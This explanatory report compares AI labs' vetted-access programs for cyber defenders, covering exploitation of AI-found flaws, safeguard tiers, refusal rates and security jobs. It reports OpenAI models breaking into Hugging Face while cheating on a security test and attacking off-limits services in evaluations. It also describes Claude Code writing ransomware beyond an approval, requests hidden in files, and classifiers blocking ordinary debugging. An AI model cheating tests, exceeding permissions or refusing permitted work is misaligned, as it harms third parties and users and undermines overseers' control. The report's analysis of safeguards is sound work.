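VulnCheck found evidence of exploitation for two of the 442 CVEs it credits to Anthropic, or 0.45%. One is in Ghost, a platform for publishing websites and newsletters. The flaw let anyone read a site's database without logging in and has a severity score of 9.1 out of 10. The other, CVE-2026-61500, is not in the list of public CVEs on Anthropic's dashboard.

Garrity takes the low number as a sign that the flaws are of little use to attackers and that Anthropic exaggerated the danger. But attackers use very few vulnerabilities of any kind. *June 2026 CVE Landscape* (2026), from another security vendor, Recorded Future, listed 60 vulnerabilities that organizations should repair first that month. Of these, 23 were in the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. About 7,500 CVEs were published worldwide each month from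 April to July, so 23 flaws would equal 0.3% of a month's total and 60 would equal 0.8%.

The comparison is rough because some of Recorded Future's 60 may have been older flaws and the two companies use different criteria. Two cases are also too few to give a precise rate. If Anthropic's flaws were a random sample, the true rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.6%. The evidence therefore doesn't show whether attackers find these flaws more or less useful than others.

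The number may be low for several other reasons. Defenders may have patched the flaws before attackers could use them, which was Glasswing's goal. Many of the CVEs are only a few months old, and attackers may still exploit them. VulnCheck also can't count attacks that nobody has detected. And many of the flaws, such as memory errors that occur only when a program opens a specially crafted file, are hard to exploit.

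If nobody attacks a flaw after it is fixed, this statistic can't easily show whether the fix worked or attackers would have ignored the flaw anyway. The Ghost flaw at least shows that some of Anthropic's findings are worth an attacker's time.

The 442 flaws are also a poor measure of the danger Anthropic described in April, which was that attackers with a similar model would find vulnerabilities nobody else knew about. Those vulnerabilities would not be on a list of flaws that Anthropic had found and reported. According to Epoch AI, when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July while trying to cheat on a security test, they used at least three previously unknown vulnerabilities in the two companies' systems. No criminal was involved, but the models found and exploited these flaws without a person directing them.

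## How does the program compare with OpenAI's trusted access for cyber defenders?

OpenAI runs a similar program called Daybreak. Like Anthropic, OpenAI checks who applicants are, loosens the safeguards for those it approves, and generally reserves help with building attacks for organizations. The main difference is that Anthropic offers the same models in every tier and varies the safeguards, while OpenAI also varies the models. Its lower tier, Daybreak Blue, loosens the safeguards on some general-purpose models, and its higher tier, Daybreak Red, adds models trained for security work.

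Daybreak Red also loosens the safeguards on OpenAI's newest general-purpose models. Individuals can't apply for it, so an independent researcher normally gets those models only with the ordinary safeguards. The same researcher can use Anthropic's newest Mythos model in the lowest tier of Anthropic's program.

### From Trusted Access for Cyber to Daybreak

OpenAI started Trusted Access for Cyber on February 5, 2026, two months before Project Glasswing. It had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model with automated monitors for suspicious cyber activity. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026), these monitors could interfere with legitimate work. Individuals could get past some of the restrictions by verifying their identity, and teams that needed more permissive models could ask to join an invite-only program.

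On April 14, a week after Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. The model could also analyze compiled programs without their source code. OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) describes plans to expand the trusted access program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. Most would get existing models with fewer interruptions. Only the highest of several new tiers included GPT-5.4-Cyber, which OpenAI would first offer to a limited group of vetted security vendors, organizations and researchers.

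GPT-5.5-Cyber followed on May 7 as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026). By June, OpenAI was calling its wider security effort Daybreak and described Trusted Access for Cyber as "the governance model for OpenAI Daybreak." OpenAI introduced the Blue and Red tiers on August 10, along with GPT-5.6-Cyber.

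GPT-6 Cyber, the fourth cyber model of the year, came out on November 5. OpenAI rates it Critical, the highest cybersecurity level in its Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how dangerous their abilities could be. Riley (2026) reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber, an Astra model* that the general-purpose GPT-6 Astra received the same rating at its launch in September. OpenAI had delayed Astra after it reached that level in testing, but then sold it widely with safeguards. Anthropic made a similar choice with Fable 5 in June, so both companies now sell very capable models to everyone and decide separately who may use them with fewer restrictions.

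### Altman's criticism of the Mythos limits

In April, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, dismissed Anthropic's restrictions on Mythos as "fear-based marketing," according to NeuronFeed's *OpenAI restricts Cyber access after criticizing Anthropic's Mythos gatekeeping*. Nine days later, on April 30, he announced that OpenAI would begin offering GPT-5.5-Cyber "to critical cyber defenders," in a post quoted by Neowin's *OpenAI doubles down on cyber defense*. TechCrunch pointed out the contrast in its headline, *After dissing Anthropic for limiting Mythos, OpenAI restricts access to Cyber, too*.

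The charge of inconsistency is partly fair. OpenAI had limited GPT-5.4-Cyber to vetted users a week before Altman's remark, and in May it chose the same kind of first users as Anthropic had. But OpenAI withheld less, because it was restricting a version with fewer guardrails while Anthropic was keeping Mythos Preview from the public altogether. Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026) reported that GPT-5.5, which was already on general sale, was nearly as good as Mythos Preview at finding and exploiting bugs.

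OpenAI also wrote in its April 14 post that it did not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves." It wanted clear, objective criteria and, over time, automated checks. Anthropic has since arguably come closer to that in one respect, because it publishes a list of the certificates, accreditations and other proof a red team can use. OpenAI names broader factors, including risk, intended use, and the applicant's "ability to strengthen the broader cybersecurity ecosystem." Somebody at OpenAI has to judge that last factor, and a small firm can't easily tell in advance whether it would pass.

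### Why OpenAI trains separate cyber models

Daybreak Blue was designed to remove the classifiers' blocks, but not the refusals that come from a model's own training. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) shows that this changes little for the most offensive work. The company measured how often its models complied with requests for help with tasks such as chaining exploits, bypassing logins, and escalating privileges.

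| Model and access | Requests completed |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, ordinary safeguards | 1.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 57.3% |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber, Daybreak Red | 95.0% |

One request was for a tool that bypasses a Mac's password prompts and decrypts the browser's cookies. A red team might need one to show what an intruder could steal, but a thief could also use it. GPT-5.6 Sol refused with or without Daybreak Blue, GPT-5.5-Cyber also refused, and GPT-5.6-Cyber answered.

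OpenAI needed a model with different training because its existing model still refused requests with the classifiers off. Anthropic has less need for one because Claude Opus 5.5 readily attempts attacks once the classifiers stop blocking them.

Each approach has a drawback. If a criminal steals a Daybreak Blue login, the model will still refuse most requests of this kind. Under Defense Access, Anthropic relies more on a classifier to recognize the attack, and any attack the classifier misses reaches a model that readily helps. But a separate model takes time to train and test. GPT-6 Cyber arrived over a month after Astra, and OpenAI's general-purpose line has since reached GPT-6.2. Anthropic can add a new model to all three tiers as soon as the model is ready, as it did with Mythos 5.2.

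The special training has reduced refusals in OpenAI's models more consistently than it has improved their performance. GPT-5.6-Cyber was better than GPT-5.6 Sol at turning known flaws into working exploits on ExploitGym, one of OpenAI's tests. It did worse than Sol on a test of finding and reporting flaws, which OpenAI attributes to the Cyber model's shorter, less detailed reports. On a harder exploitation test, Sol did better when both models had 300 turns, but the gap narrowed at 600.

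OpenAI considers GPT-6 Cyber better than Astra on most cyber tasks, but Irregular, which also tests Anthropic's models, found the two broadly comparable except on long, multi-step tasks, as Riley reports. Neither model got past the fully hardened targets in OpenAI's challenges. A penetration tester may therefore benefit more from GPT-6 Cyber refusing fewer requests than from any extra skill.

After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI also used the training to make the model stay within its permissions. The company built a test for GPT-6 Cyber that gives the model a difficult assignment in an environment with other services that are easy to break into but off limits. Without safety instructions, GPT-6 Cyber attacked one of these services in 0.07% of runs, compared with 5.51% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. When GPT-6 Cyber was given safety instructions, testers observed no violations.

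That is a large improvement on a problem Anthropic has also had. Anthropic's figures come from re-creations of its past incidents, which it knew to be difficult cases, so they can't be compared with OpenAI's.

### Which models each tier covers

At the end of November, OpenAI listed the following access.

| OpenAI models | Without approval | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
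| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards, with an exception | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Ordinary safeguards | Ordinary safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

The exception covers Blue users whose organization also has Red. Only customers who already had GPT-5.5-Cyber can still use it, and OpenAI will remove it from the API on February 1, 2027.

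The two companies' approaches therefore differ less clearly than they did in August. For its newest general-purpose models, OpenAI does what Anthropic does. It uses the same model and loosens the safeguards for a vetted group, although it requires the higher tier for that. Riley reported on November 5 that OpenAI was extending early access to Astra through Daybreak Blue to more organizations and to individual researchers. The list from the end of the month doesn't show this access for people outside organizations with Red, so OpenAI may be granting it case by case.

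OpenAI first released GPT-6 Cyber to a select group within Daybreak Red and promised it to the rest of the tier over the following weeks. Until the whole tier has access, Daybreak effectively has three levels, like Anthropic's program.

### The two programs side by side

| | Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | OpenAI's Daybreak |
|---|---|---|
| Levels | Three | Two, plus separate approval for GPT-6 Cyber |
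| What changes between levels | Safeguards | Safeguards and models |
| Individuals | Defense Access | Daybreak Blue; a few have Red as an exception |
| Work at the lowest level | Malware analysis, incident response, confirming flaws | Malware analysis, incident response, code review, sorting flaws, checking patches |
| Work at higher levels | Penetration tests and exploits; then attacks on critical infrastructure to test it | Advanced authorized security assessments and vulnerability research |
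| Proof | Photo ID, description of work, and listed evidence for red teams | Identity check, and details of the organization, its skills and its planned work |
| Data retention | Required, unless the organization has an exemption | Approval doesn't include zero retention |
| Serving customers | Separate approval for each service or product | Separate partner program |
| US government's role in admission | Joint review for Specialized Access | None described |
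| Published test of the tiers | Simulated attacks blocked and completed | Advanced requests completed |

**Logins and keys.** OpenAI required hardware security keys on individuals' Daybreak accounts from September 1, while Anthropic's Defense Access will accept any kind of multi-factor authentication until December 15. To protect API access against theft, Anthropic is getting rid of long-lived keys. OpenAI still uses keys for GPT-6 Cyber, but by default it accepts requests only from network addresses the customer has registered, so a thief can't simply use a stolen key from another network.

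OpenAI also leaves the looser safeguards off until someone turns them on. After an administrator grants access, a user of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, turns on a setting before making a request, and a program specifies Daybreak in each API request. Anthropic instead assigns a tier to a workspace, role or account. OpenAI's approach prevents accidental use of the looser safeguards, but someone who has taken over an approved account could also turn them on.

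**Permitted work.** Anthropic bans some acts in every tier, including denial-of-service attacks. Under OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy, whether dual-use work is legitimate depends mainly on intent and permission. A client that wants to know whether its website would survive a flood of traffic might get it tested more easily with an OpenAI model, although some of OpenAI's safeguards still apply after approval.

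**Data retention.** In April, OpenAI warned that customers without data retention might face limits on its permissive models, because it would see less of what they did. These customers can now use GPT-6 Cyber if they set up OpenAI's Private Safety Processing. The name suggests an automated check that keeps the data private, like Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, but the published instructions for Daybreak don't explain how it works.

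AWS customers can get access more easily from OpenAI than from Anthropic. OpenAI offers both tiers through Bedrock (*Daybreak models are now available on AWS*), while Anthropic admits only Bedrock organizations with a retention exemption. However, the Daybreak models listed for Bedrock, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber, are older ones.

**Serving customers.** Ordinary Daybreak approval doesn't cover a company's customers. Security vendors can apply to the Daybreak Cyber Partner Program, which lets them use either tier in products, managed services and client work, according to OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands*. This appears to go further than Anthropic's program, which so far accepts products only for defensive work under Defense Access.

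**Government involvement.** Officials have influenced both programs. Talks with cybersecurity and national security leaders in US federal and state government helped shape OpenAI's approach, according to the Japanese version of its May announcement. But the government has treated the two companies differently. On June 22, while export controls kept Anthropic's newest models offline, OpenAI released an improved GPT-5.5-Cyber. Axios' *White House quiet on OpenAI's Mythos-like model* (2026) does not establish why OpenAI was free to do so, and neither OpenAI nor the White House answered Axios' questions.

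Within days, at the government's request, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to about 20 organizations that the government had approved. On the same day, the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to roughly 100 companies and federal agencies, according to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. OpenAI called its restriction temporary and did not want government-controlled access to become normal. So although OpenAI describes no government role in reviewing Daybreak applications, a government decision could also keep its customers from getting a model or take away one they already use.

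### Example: the five-person testing firm

The firm of five penetration testers discussed earlier has no accreditation or published vulnerability findings. Anthropic asks such a firm to submit a fixed set of documents and to register separately before it can work for clients.

A firm's administrator submits a single application to OpenAI for both the API and Codex. The firm describes its skills and the work it wants to do, but OpenAI's general instructions don't require a minimum business age or particular certificates. This could help a good firm that lacks the right paperwork, but it also makes the outcome harder to predict. OpenAI also gives no target for how long a decision takes.

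The testers could use Daybreak Blue, the recommended starting point, to check suspected flaws and analyze malware. But the model would probably refuse to produce a working chain of exploits, judging by the 2.0% completion rate for GPT-5.6 Sol. For that they need Daybreak Red, which is open to them as a business and would give them GPT-5.6-Cyber and looser safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra.

To use GPT-6 Cyber, they would need further approval and a verified security setup. Testers who use the API from hotels or clients' offices would have to route their traffic through an address the firm has registered.

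OpenAI's rules on client work are less clear than Anthropic's. It allows users to run Daybreak on systems they don't own if they have explicit permission to test them, which suggests the five could test a client's network once the client agrees. But OpenAI also limits Daybreak to internal use and forbids extending it to customers or "customer-facing workflows." A penetration test for a paying client may or may not be allowed under that limit. The partner program expressly covers client engagements, so the firm should ask OpenAI whether it has to join the program before accepting a job that depends on Daybreak.

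The firm might reasonably apply to both companies, since much of the information would be the same. If one of the testers applied alone, neither program would normally offer help with exploits. Anthropic would give the tester Mythos 5.2 with safeguards loosened for defensive work, and OpenAI would offer the same kind of help on models such as GPT-6 Sol.

### Why the published results don't settle which is better

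In June, GPT-5.5-Cyber scored 85.6% on CyberGym, a test of whether a model can reproduce known flaws, and Mythos 5 scored 83.8%, according to Axios. If each company tested its own model, as is usual, the gap of about two points could easily come from different tools, time limits or numbers of attempts. Both models now have successors.

Irregular's work is a better starting point because the firm has tested both companies' models. In Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, Astra solved 86 of the 226 challenges in the FrontierCyber benchmark, up from 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. The firm also ran Astra on CyScenarioBench, which Anthropic uses, but a fair comparison there would still require the same scenarios and computing budget.

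Anthropic and OpenAI have both searched Firefox for vulnerabilities, but at different times. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Approved Defenders and Rates It Critical* (2026) reports that after Mozilla had fixed the 271 vulnerabilities from its work with Mythos Preview, GPT-6 Cyber found 81 previously unknown ones, counting only those Mozilla rated high severity, and showed that 30 known problems were worse than reported. The later search is impressive because Mozilla had already removed so many flaws, but it doesn't show that GPT-6 Cyber would beat a current Mythos model on the same code.

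OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Cyber reproduced 1,724 vulnerabilities in Linux and wrote working exploits for 948 of them. GPT-5.6 Sol had managed 166 with the same research tools. This result measures how well the model exploits flaws, while Anthropic's figure of 129,000 counts flaws that partners discovered.

OpenAI's figure for Codex Security, its scanning product, would be a closer comparison to Glasswing's count. By April, the product had contributed to fixing more than 3,000 high and critical vulnerabilities. Anthropic reported over 33,000 of that severity from its partners and its own scans, but its figure counts flaws found rather than fixed and covers a later period, so the difference is weak evidence of which program has made software safer.

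In testing their tiers, OpenAI counted how often a model complied with a single request, while Anthropic counted how often a model attempting a whole attack was stopped or succeeded. Both found that their lower tier holds back most offensive work, but neither measured how often it interrupts ordinary defensive work.

The companies' funding is also hard to compare. OpenAI is offering defenders $1 billion in Daybreak credits, far more than the $100 million Anthropic committed to Glasswing and the $35 million in its later fund. But credits are worth only as much as the work people do with them, and they can cost a company much less than their face value to provide.

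### Google's Fairwind Program

Google runs the closest equivalent among other large developers. Its *Proactive cyber defense for governments and enterprises* describes the Fairwind Program, which gives advanced Gemini models to a trusted group of cloud customers, government agencies and security partners. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* says the program gives priority for early access to governments, healthcare providers and telecommunications services. In September, Google also offered its new Gemini 4 Argon to vetted defenders first.

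Fairwind's focus on giving a chosen group a head start makes it more like the original Glasswing than the current Cyber Verification Program. But Google has also trained a separate cyber model, as OpenAI has. In July, Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber, a version of its smaller, cheaper Flash model for finding and patching vulnerabilities. It planned to offer the model only to governments and trusted partners, and only through CodeMender, its tool for repairing code. Offering the model only through CodeMender limits what users can ask for, much as offering Mythos inside Claude Security does, so the model is a poor substitute for Red Team Access or Daybreak Red.

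## What do security professionals say about the expansion and about their jobs?

Security professionals who commented on the October expansion worried more about what happens to the flaws Claude finds than about who gets to use it. The sharpest complaints about restricted access date from April to June, when far fewer defenders could use a Mythos model. US employers advertised about a quarter fewer security positions in the first nine months of 2026 than in the same period of 2025. AI may explain part of that drop, but the data end before the program expanded.

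### Do more findings mean less risk?

The day after the announcement, Todd quoted three security executives in the trade publication SecureWorld. All three commented on the small number of AI-discovered flaws that attackers have exploited.

Ram Varadarajan, chief executive of Acalvio, took the low number as a sign that finding flaws "was never the real bottleneck." In Varadarajan's view, companies struggle more to work out which flaws matter and to stop attacks on them, and doing both takes "architectural defenses" as well as fast discovery. Acalvio sells decoys that expose intruders inside a network, so it profits from that advice.

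Diana Kelley, chief information security officer (CISO) at Noma Security, argued that a flaw can be worth fixing before anyone attacks it, but that a large CVE count doesn't prove a program's value. A flaw on an exposed critical system is far more urgent than one behind effective isolation. Aviv Nahum, who runs Above Security, similarly said that attackers choose flaws they can reach and profit from.

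Kelley's position fits the evidence best. Todd cites VulnCheck's finding that attackers had exploited 14 of 1,061 AI-discovered vulnerabilities (1.3%) by mid-2026, roughly the same rate as for vulnerabilities overall. Since attackers use few flaws of any kind, the low rate doesn't show whether discovery was a bottleneck. Some findings clearly matter. Daniel Stenberg, who considered most of the OSS Scanner reports on curl trivial, also credited Anthropic with a significant vulnerability that curl fixed in October, according to DIGIT's *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Excels at Finding Flaws* (2026).

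The expansion helps with only part of the problem Kelley describes. Defense Access lets a security team use Claude to help confirm that a flaw is real. To decide how urgent the flaw is, the team must also know which of its machines run the software and whether outsiders can reach them, and many companies keep poor records of both.

### Does wider access help defenders more than attackers?

In June, when export controls had taken Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline, a loosely organized group of prominent security practitioners urged the Trump administration to reverse course, arguing that the restrictions hurt defenders more than attackers. The group included security chiefs, researchers and executives at Adobe, Zoom and Sophos, according to Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026).

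Their argument is stronger if attackers already have good tools. Antoine Carossio, chief technology officer of Escape, says attackers use AI to find and combine flaws faster than human teams can review them. Escape sells an AI penetration testing product and belongs to the CVP, so he has a commercial interest in that view. Guillermo Rauch, chief executive of the web hosting company Vercel, wrote on social media after an April breach that he strongly suspected the attackers were "significantly accelerated by AI." He inferred this from their speed and their knowledge of Vercel's systems, which is suggestive, but a skilled human team could have shown both.

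The best argument for having a barrier is that the same security work can help both attackers and defenders. For that reason, van de Meer, the German researcher whom Opus 5.5's classifiers interrupted in September, would have been more worried if Anthropic had no barrier at all.

The June appeal is a good argument against taking a model away from everyone, and it is compatible with van de Meer's argument, also a good one, that not everyone should get the unfiltered version. Checking users before giving them access is consistent with both, provided the checks work.

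In April, Helton questioned whether Anthropic's approvals unlocked only the work they were meant to cover. After Anthropic approved Helton for dual-use work, Helton asked Claude Code to write ransomware, which the approval explicitly did not cover, and it complied. Helton also said the vetting "wasn't exactly robust." This was one person's test of Opus 4.7 under the first Cyber Verification Program, so it may not describe the current tiers, but it shows that an approval could loosen more restrictions than Anthropic intended.

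Defenders also benefit from finding flaws only if they can fix them. ProPublica's *Anthropic’s New AI Model Can Identify More Software Bugs Than Ever* (2026) describes a mid-May meeting where dozens of Microsoft engineers and managers discussed Glasswing while the company raced to fix its code. If Microsoft struggles to keep up, a regional hospital with a few technicians will struggle more, and an attacker needs only one flaw that the hospital hasn't fixed.

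### Should a private company decide who counts as a defender?

*Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog, criticized the original Glasswing because a private company was deciding by itself whose infrastructure to defend first. Axios reported in June that organizations had spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview. It also pointed out that selective access lets AI companies make money from powerful models while keeping them from attackers. A company that sells a product and also decides who can buy it has a reason to favor large customers, even if it never does.

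Schneier objected in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that Anthropic was asking the public to trust it without releasing details. He suspected something "fishy" about the data and rejected the common belief that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws.

Schneier's doubts about Mythos's lead weaken the complaint about Anthropic's power. If other models are as good, a defender whom Anthropic turns away can use one of them. The performance of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which came close to Mythos Preview, largely supports his doubts. But OpenAI also vets defenders who need help with exploits, so a defender whom Anthropic rejects can apply there but may be turned away again.

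The objection about data has held up better. Anthropic has since published more about its open-source findings, but still only totals for its partners.

Many practitioners were no happier with the government as gatekeeper. In Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026), Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, said the June order had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research." Others feared that American companies would stop building tools for defenders. They haven't so far, as Anthropic has since expanded its program and OpenAI has released two more cyber models. The order may still have made the companies more cautious in ways outsiders can't see.

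Helton compares the CVP to the "know your customer" rules that banks must follow. A bank verifies who opens an account, learns what that customer's normal activity looks like, and examines risky customers more closely. The CVP likewise checks identities, uses classifiers and monitoring, and requires extra vetting for offensive work.

Banks are also private companies, and few people object when they check their customers. But US law requires those checks and can hold a bank liable for ignoring crime, while Anthropic sets most of its own rules. Helton was unsure whether Anthropic's motive was safety or protection from lawsuits.

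One possible compromise is the banking model, in which the law sets minimum standards and companies apply them. A known drawback is that some banks turn away small, unusual customers because checking them costs nearly as much as checking large ones.

### Are small firms and independent researchers at a disadvantage?

The expansion gave security professionals better access to Mythos models for defensive work. Todd reported that Defense Access was open to operators of critical infrastructure "of any size," including regional hospitals and municipal utilities, and to smaller security firms. Before October, these organizations could use a Mythos model directly only if Anthropic had picked them for Glasswing.

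Carossio says the program is how a small security team "keeps pace with everything their engineering org ships." AppSec Santa, written by a researcher who works alone, was also positive about the first CVP. The researcher was blocked at first and approved hours later, and explained that the system can't identify users until it has verified them.

Both comments come from people Anthropic admitted. A beginner could have a harder time. Todd and Claims Journal both said the individual researchers eligible in October were those with a record of reported vulnerabilities. Someone without one would have to find flaws before people with better tools did, in order to qualify for the same tools. Anthropic does not list such a record among its current requirements for Defense Access, so the barrier may be lower than those reports suggest.

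Independent researchers are worse off than before for offensive work, because only organizations can get Red Team Access. *Anthropic Mythos, Security Program Politics, Vulnerability Research is Cooked* highlighted the argument that language models will "democratize" elite vulnerability hunting. If so, permission could replace skill as the main constraint. A talented independent researcher used to be able to do work that most companies couldn't. A less skilled employee with Red Team Access may now be able to do some of that work, while the independent researcher's requests run into the classifiers.

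Anthropic's best defense of the rule is that it can demand more of a company than of one person. A company can run background checks, control its devices and name an officer who takes responsibility. But a sole trader could arrange most of that about as easily as a two-person company, so the rule is a rough substitute for judging each applicant.

Escape's researchers use their CVP access for work that contributes to Cascade, the company's penetration testing product. Under Anthropic's current rules, a small new vendor probably couldn't build the abilities of Red Team Access into a similar product, which gives such vendors a reason to choose OpenAI's partner program.

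### Do the safeguards still block too much legitimate work?

Dianne Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, acknowledged to Axios in June that the company's safeguards block some legitimate work. The blocked work can be ordinary. Van de Meer ran into the safeguards several times while tracing a crash in PHP, a programming language, to a bug in the FreeBSD operating system. They also blocked Helton's request for interesting patterns in the settings for git hooks, scripts that run automatically when a programmer saves or shares code. Attackers can abuse git hooks, so Helton's request was closer to dual use than van de Meer's.

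According to Van de Meer, a likely cause is that the classifiers examine everything the model reads, including files, search results, stored memories and material from connected apps. A programmer could therefore ask an innocent question and be blocked because a log file in the same folder contains traces of an attack. The programmer can't easily fix that by rewording the question.

Anthropic needs to check this material because an attacker could otherwise put a forbidden request in a file and ask Claude to follow it. The obvious remedy for professionals is to apply to the CVP, as van de Meer and Helton both did. It is a poor one for a programmer who debugs a crash twice a year and would have to submit a passport to apply. Better classifiers would help that programmer more than wider membership would.

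People are more likely to write about being blocked than about working without interruption, so these accounts can't show how common blocks are. The few measured rates come from older models or from tests that don't resemble everyday work.

### What parts of a security job can AI do?

AI can already do much of the routine work of sorting alerts, reviewing code and running standard penetration tests. Anthropic lets every customer use Claude for the first two. Anthropic says the success rate on the CyberGym test has risen from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% this year. Under Red Team Access, Opus 5.5 completed about two thirds of its simulated attacks.

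Carossio argues that companies need continuous testing rather than tests at a single point in time. A firm that sends two testers to a client for a week each year can't offer that without automation. Schneier on Security's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Means for the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026) predicts that "VulnOps" will become a standard part of software development. AI agents would repeatedly try exploits against a working copy of a system until only real flaws and confirmed fixes remained. That would automate much of the checking that people now do by hand.

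Others expect the volume of findings to create more work for people. The Internet Governance Project's *AI Project Glasswing and the Changing Institutional Economics of Bugs* (2026) argues that the bottleneck is confirming that a patch fixes the cause of a flaw without breaking anything else. It cites an evaluation by Team Atlanta, a research group that builds automated bug-fixing systems, in which about 20% of the patches from even the best setup were wrong despite passing every automated check.

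Most often, a wrong patch removed the flaw but changed how the program normally behaved. The next most common mistake was to treat only the symptom. Suppose a program crashes when someone enters a name too long for the memory set aside for it. A bad patch sets aside more memory, so the test that caused the crash now passes, but an attacker can still crash the program with a longer name.

If 20 of 100 patches are wrong but all 100 pass the automated tests, somebody has to read every patch to find the wrong ones. In its coverage of the expansion, The Hacker News cited research by the security company Veracode in which about 44% of AI coding tasks introduced a security risk. That figure covers code generation in general, so it isn't an error rate for patches.

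Human checking is needed today because Anthropic has far more findings than its reviewers can handle, but that need may not last. The Internet Governance Project's April article describes rapid improvement, and a model that catches its own bad patches would require fewer reviewers.

More checking work also doesn't automatically mean more jobs, because employers have to decide to fund them. Many open-source maintainers are volunteers, and Microsoft could move engineers from other projects instead of hiring.

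### What have employers done?

The staffing firm CyberSN's *Cybersecurity Jobs Report, 2026 through September* (2026) counted 235,786 US security job postings in the first nine months of this year. The count for the same period a year earlier was 320,210, so postings fell by 26.4%. CyberSN removed duplicate postings and sorted the rest by the work they described rather than by job title.

The sample is large, but CyberSN cautions that it counts "postings, not people." If fewer employees leave, companies post fewer openings even if employment stays the same. One posting can also lead to several hires or none. The drop is therefore good evidence that new security jobs have become harder to find, but weak evidence that employers have cut existing ones.

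The kinds of jobs affected don't clearly point to AI as the cause. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26%, Hitting Four Year Low* (Coker, 2026) reports a particularly large decline in postings for leaders such as CISOs and security directors. Automating routine tasks such as sorting alerts doesn't replace a CISO, so it can't easily explain that part of the drop. Tighter budgets or lower turnover among executives could explain it.

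Compliance jobs, which involve showing that a company follows security rules, gained share of job postings, according to *The cyber talent shortage?* (Zorz, 2026). But total postings fell 26.4%, so the number of compliance postings may still have fallen. A category that made up 10% of postings last year would need to reach about 13.6% this year to stay level.

Demand has grown for people who can work with AI. *US Cybersecurity Job Postings Fall 26.4% as AI Roles Grow* (Curry, 2026) reports that AI roles increased while total postings fell. The AI Workforce Consortium, an industry group led by Cisco, found that the number of security job ads requiring AI skills had doubled, according to *Cybersecurity Job Ads Requiring AI Skills Double* (Coker, 2026). Some of these ads may describe the same jobs as before, with AI skills added to the requirements. The consortium's members sell AI products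 and training, so they have an interest in the finding.

The most direct claim that people are losing jobs to AI comes from Barracuda, a company that sells security products. *AI is taking cybersecurity jobs at junior and experienced levels alike* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes Barracuda's October report on security careers. According to the report, employers were cutting roles while looking for people who can manage threats and check what the tools produce. If experienced workers are losing jobs too, seniority offers less protection than many people assume. But an employer that cuts costs may blame AI because that sounds better than admitting it is short of money.

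These findings are consistent if employers want fewer security workers overall but more who can supervise AI. For example, a company might replace five people who sort alerts with two who check a model's decisions. The AI-skills figures would rise even though the company had three fewer jobs.

None of these studies isolates the effect of Anthropic's program. CyberSN's count ends on September 30, six days before the expansion, and includes three months from before Glasswing began. Even for the months after Glasswing began, it can't separate Claude's effect from that of OpenAI's models, other automation or ordinary budget cuts.

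### What could happen to bug bounties?

Bug bounty hunters are more exposed to losing income than employees are, because a bounty usually goes only to the first person who reports a flaw. When Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in a single Firefox release, outsiders lost the chance to report them. Hunters who use similar models also compete for the same flaws, so more of their reports will arrive second and earn nothing.

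AI could also raise a hunter's income by making each search faster. But many bounty programs pay more for showing how much damage an attacker could do with a flaw, and Defense Access limits Claude's help with that. A hunter could use Claude to find and confirm a password flaw, then have to work out alone how to use it to reach the customer database and earn the larger reward.
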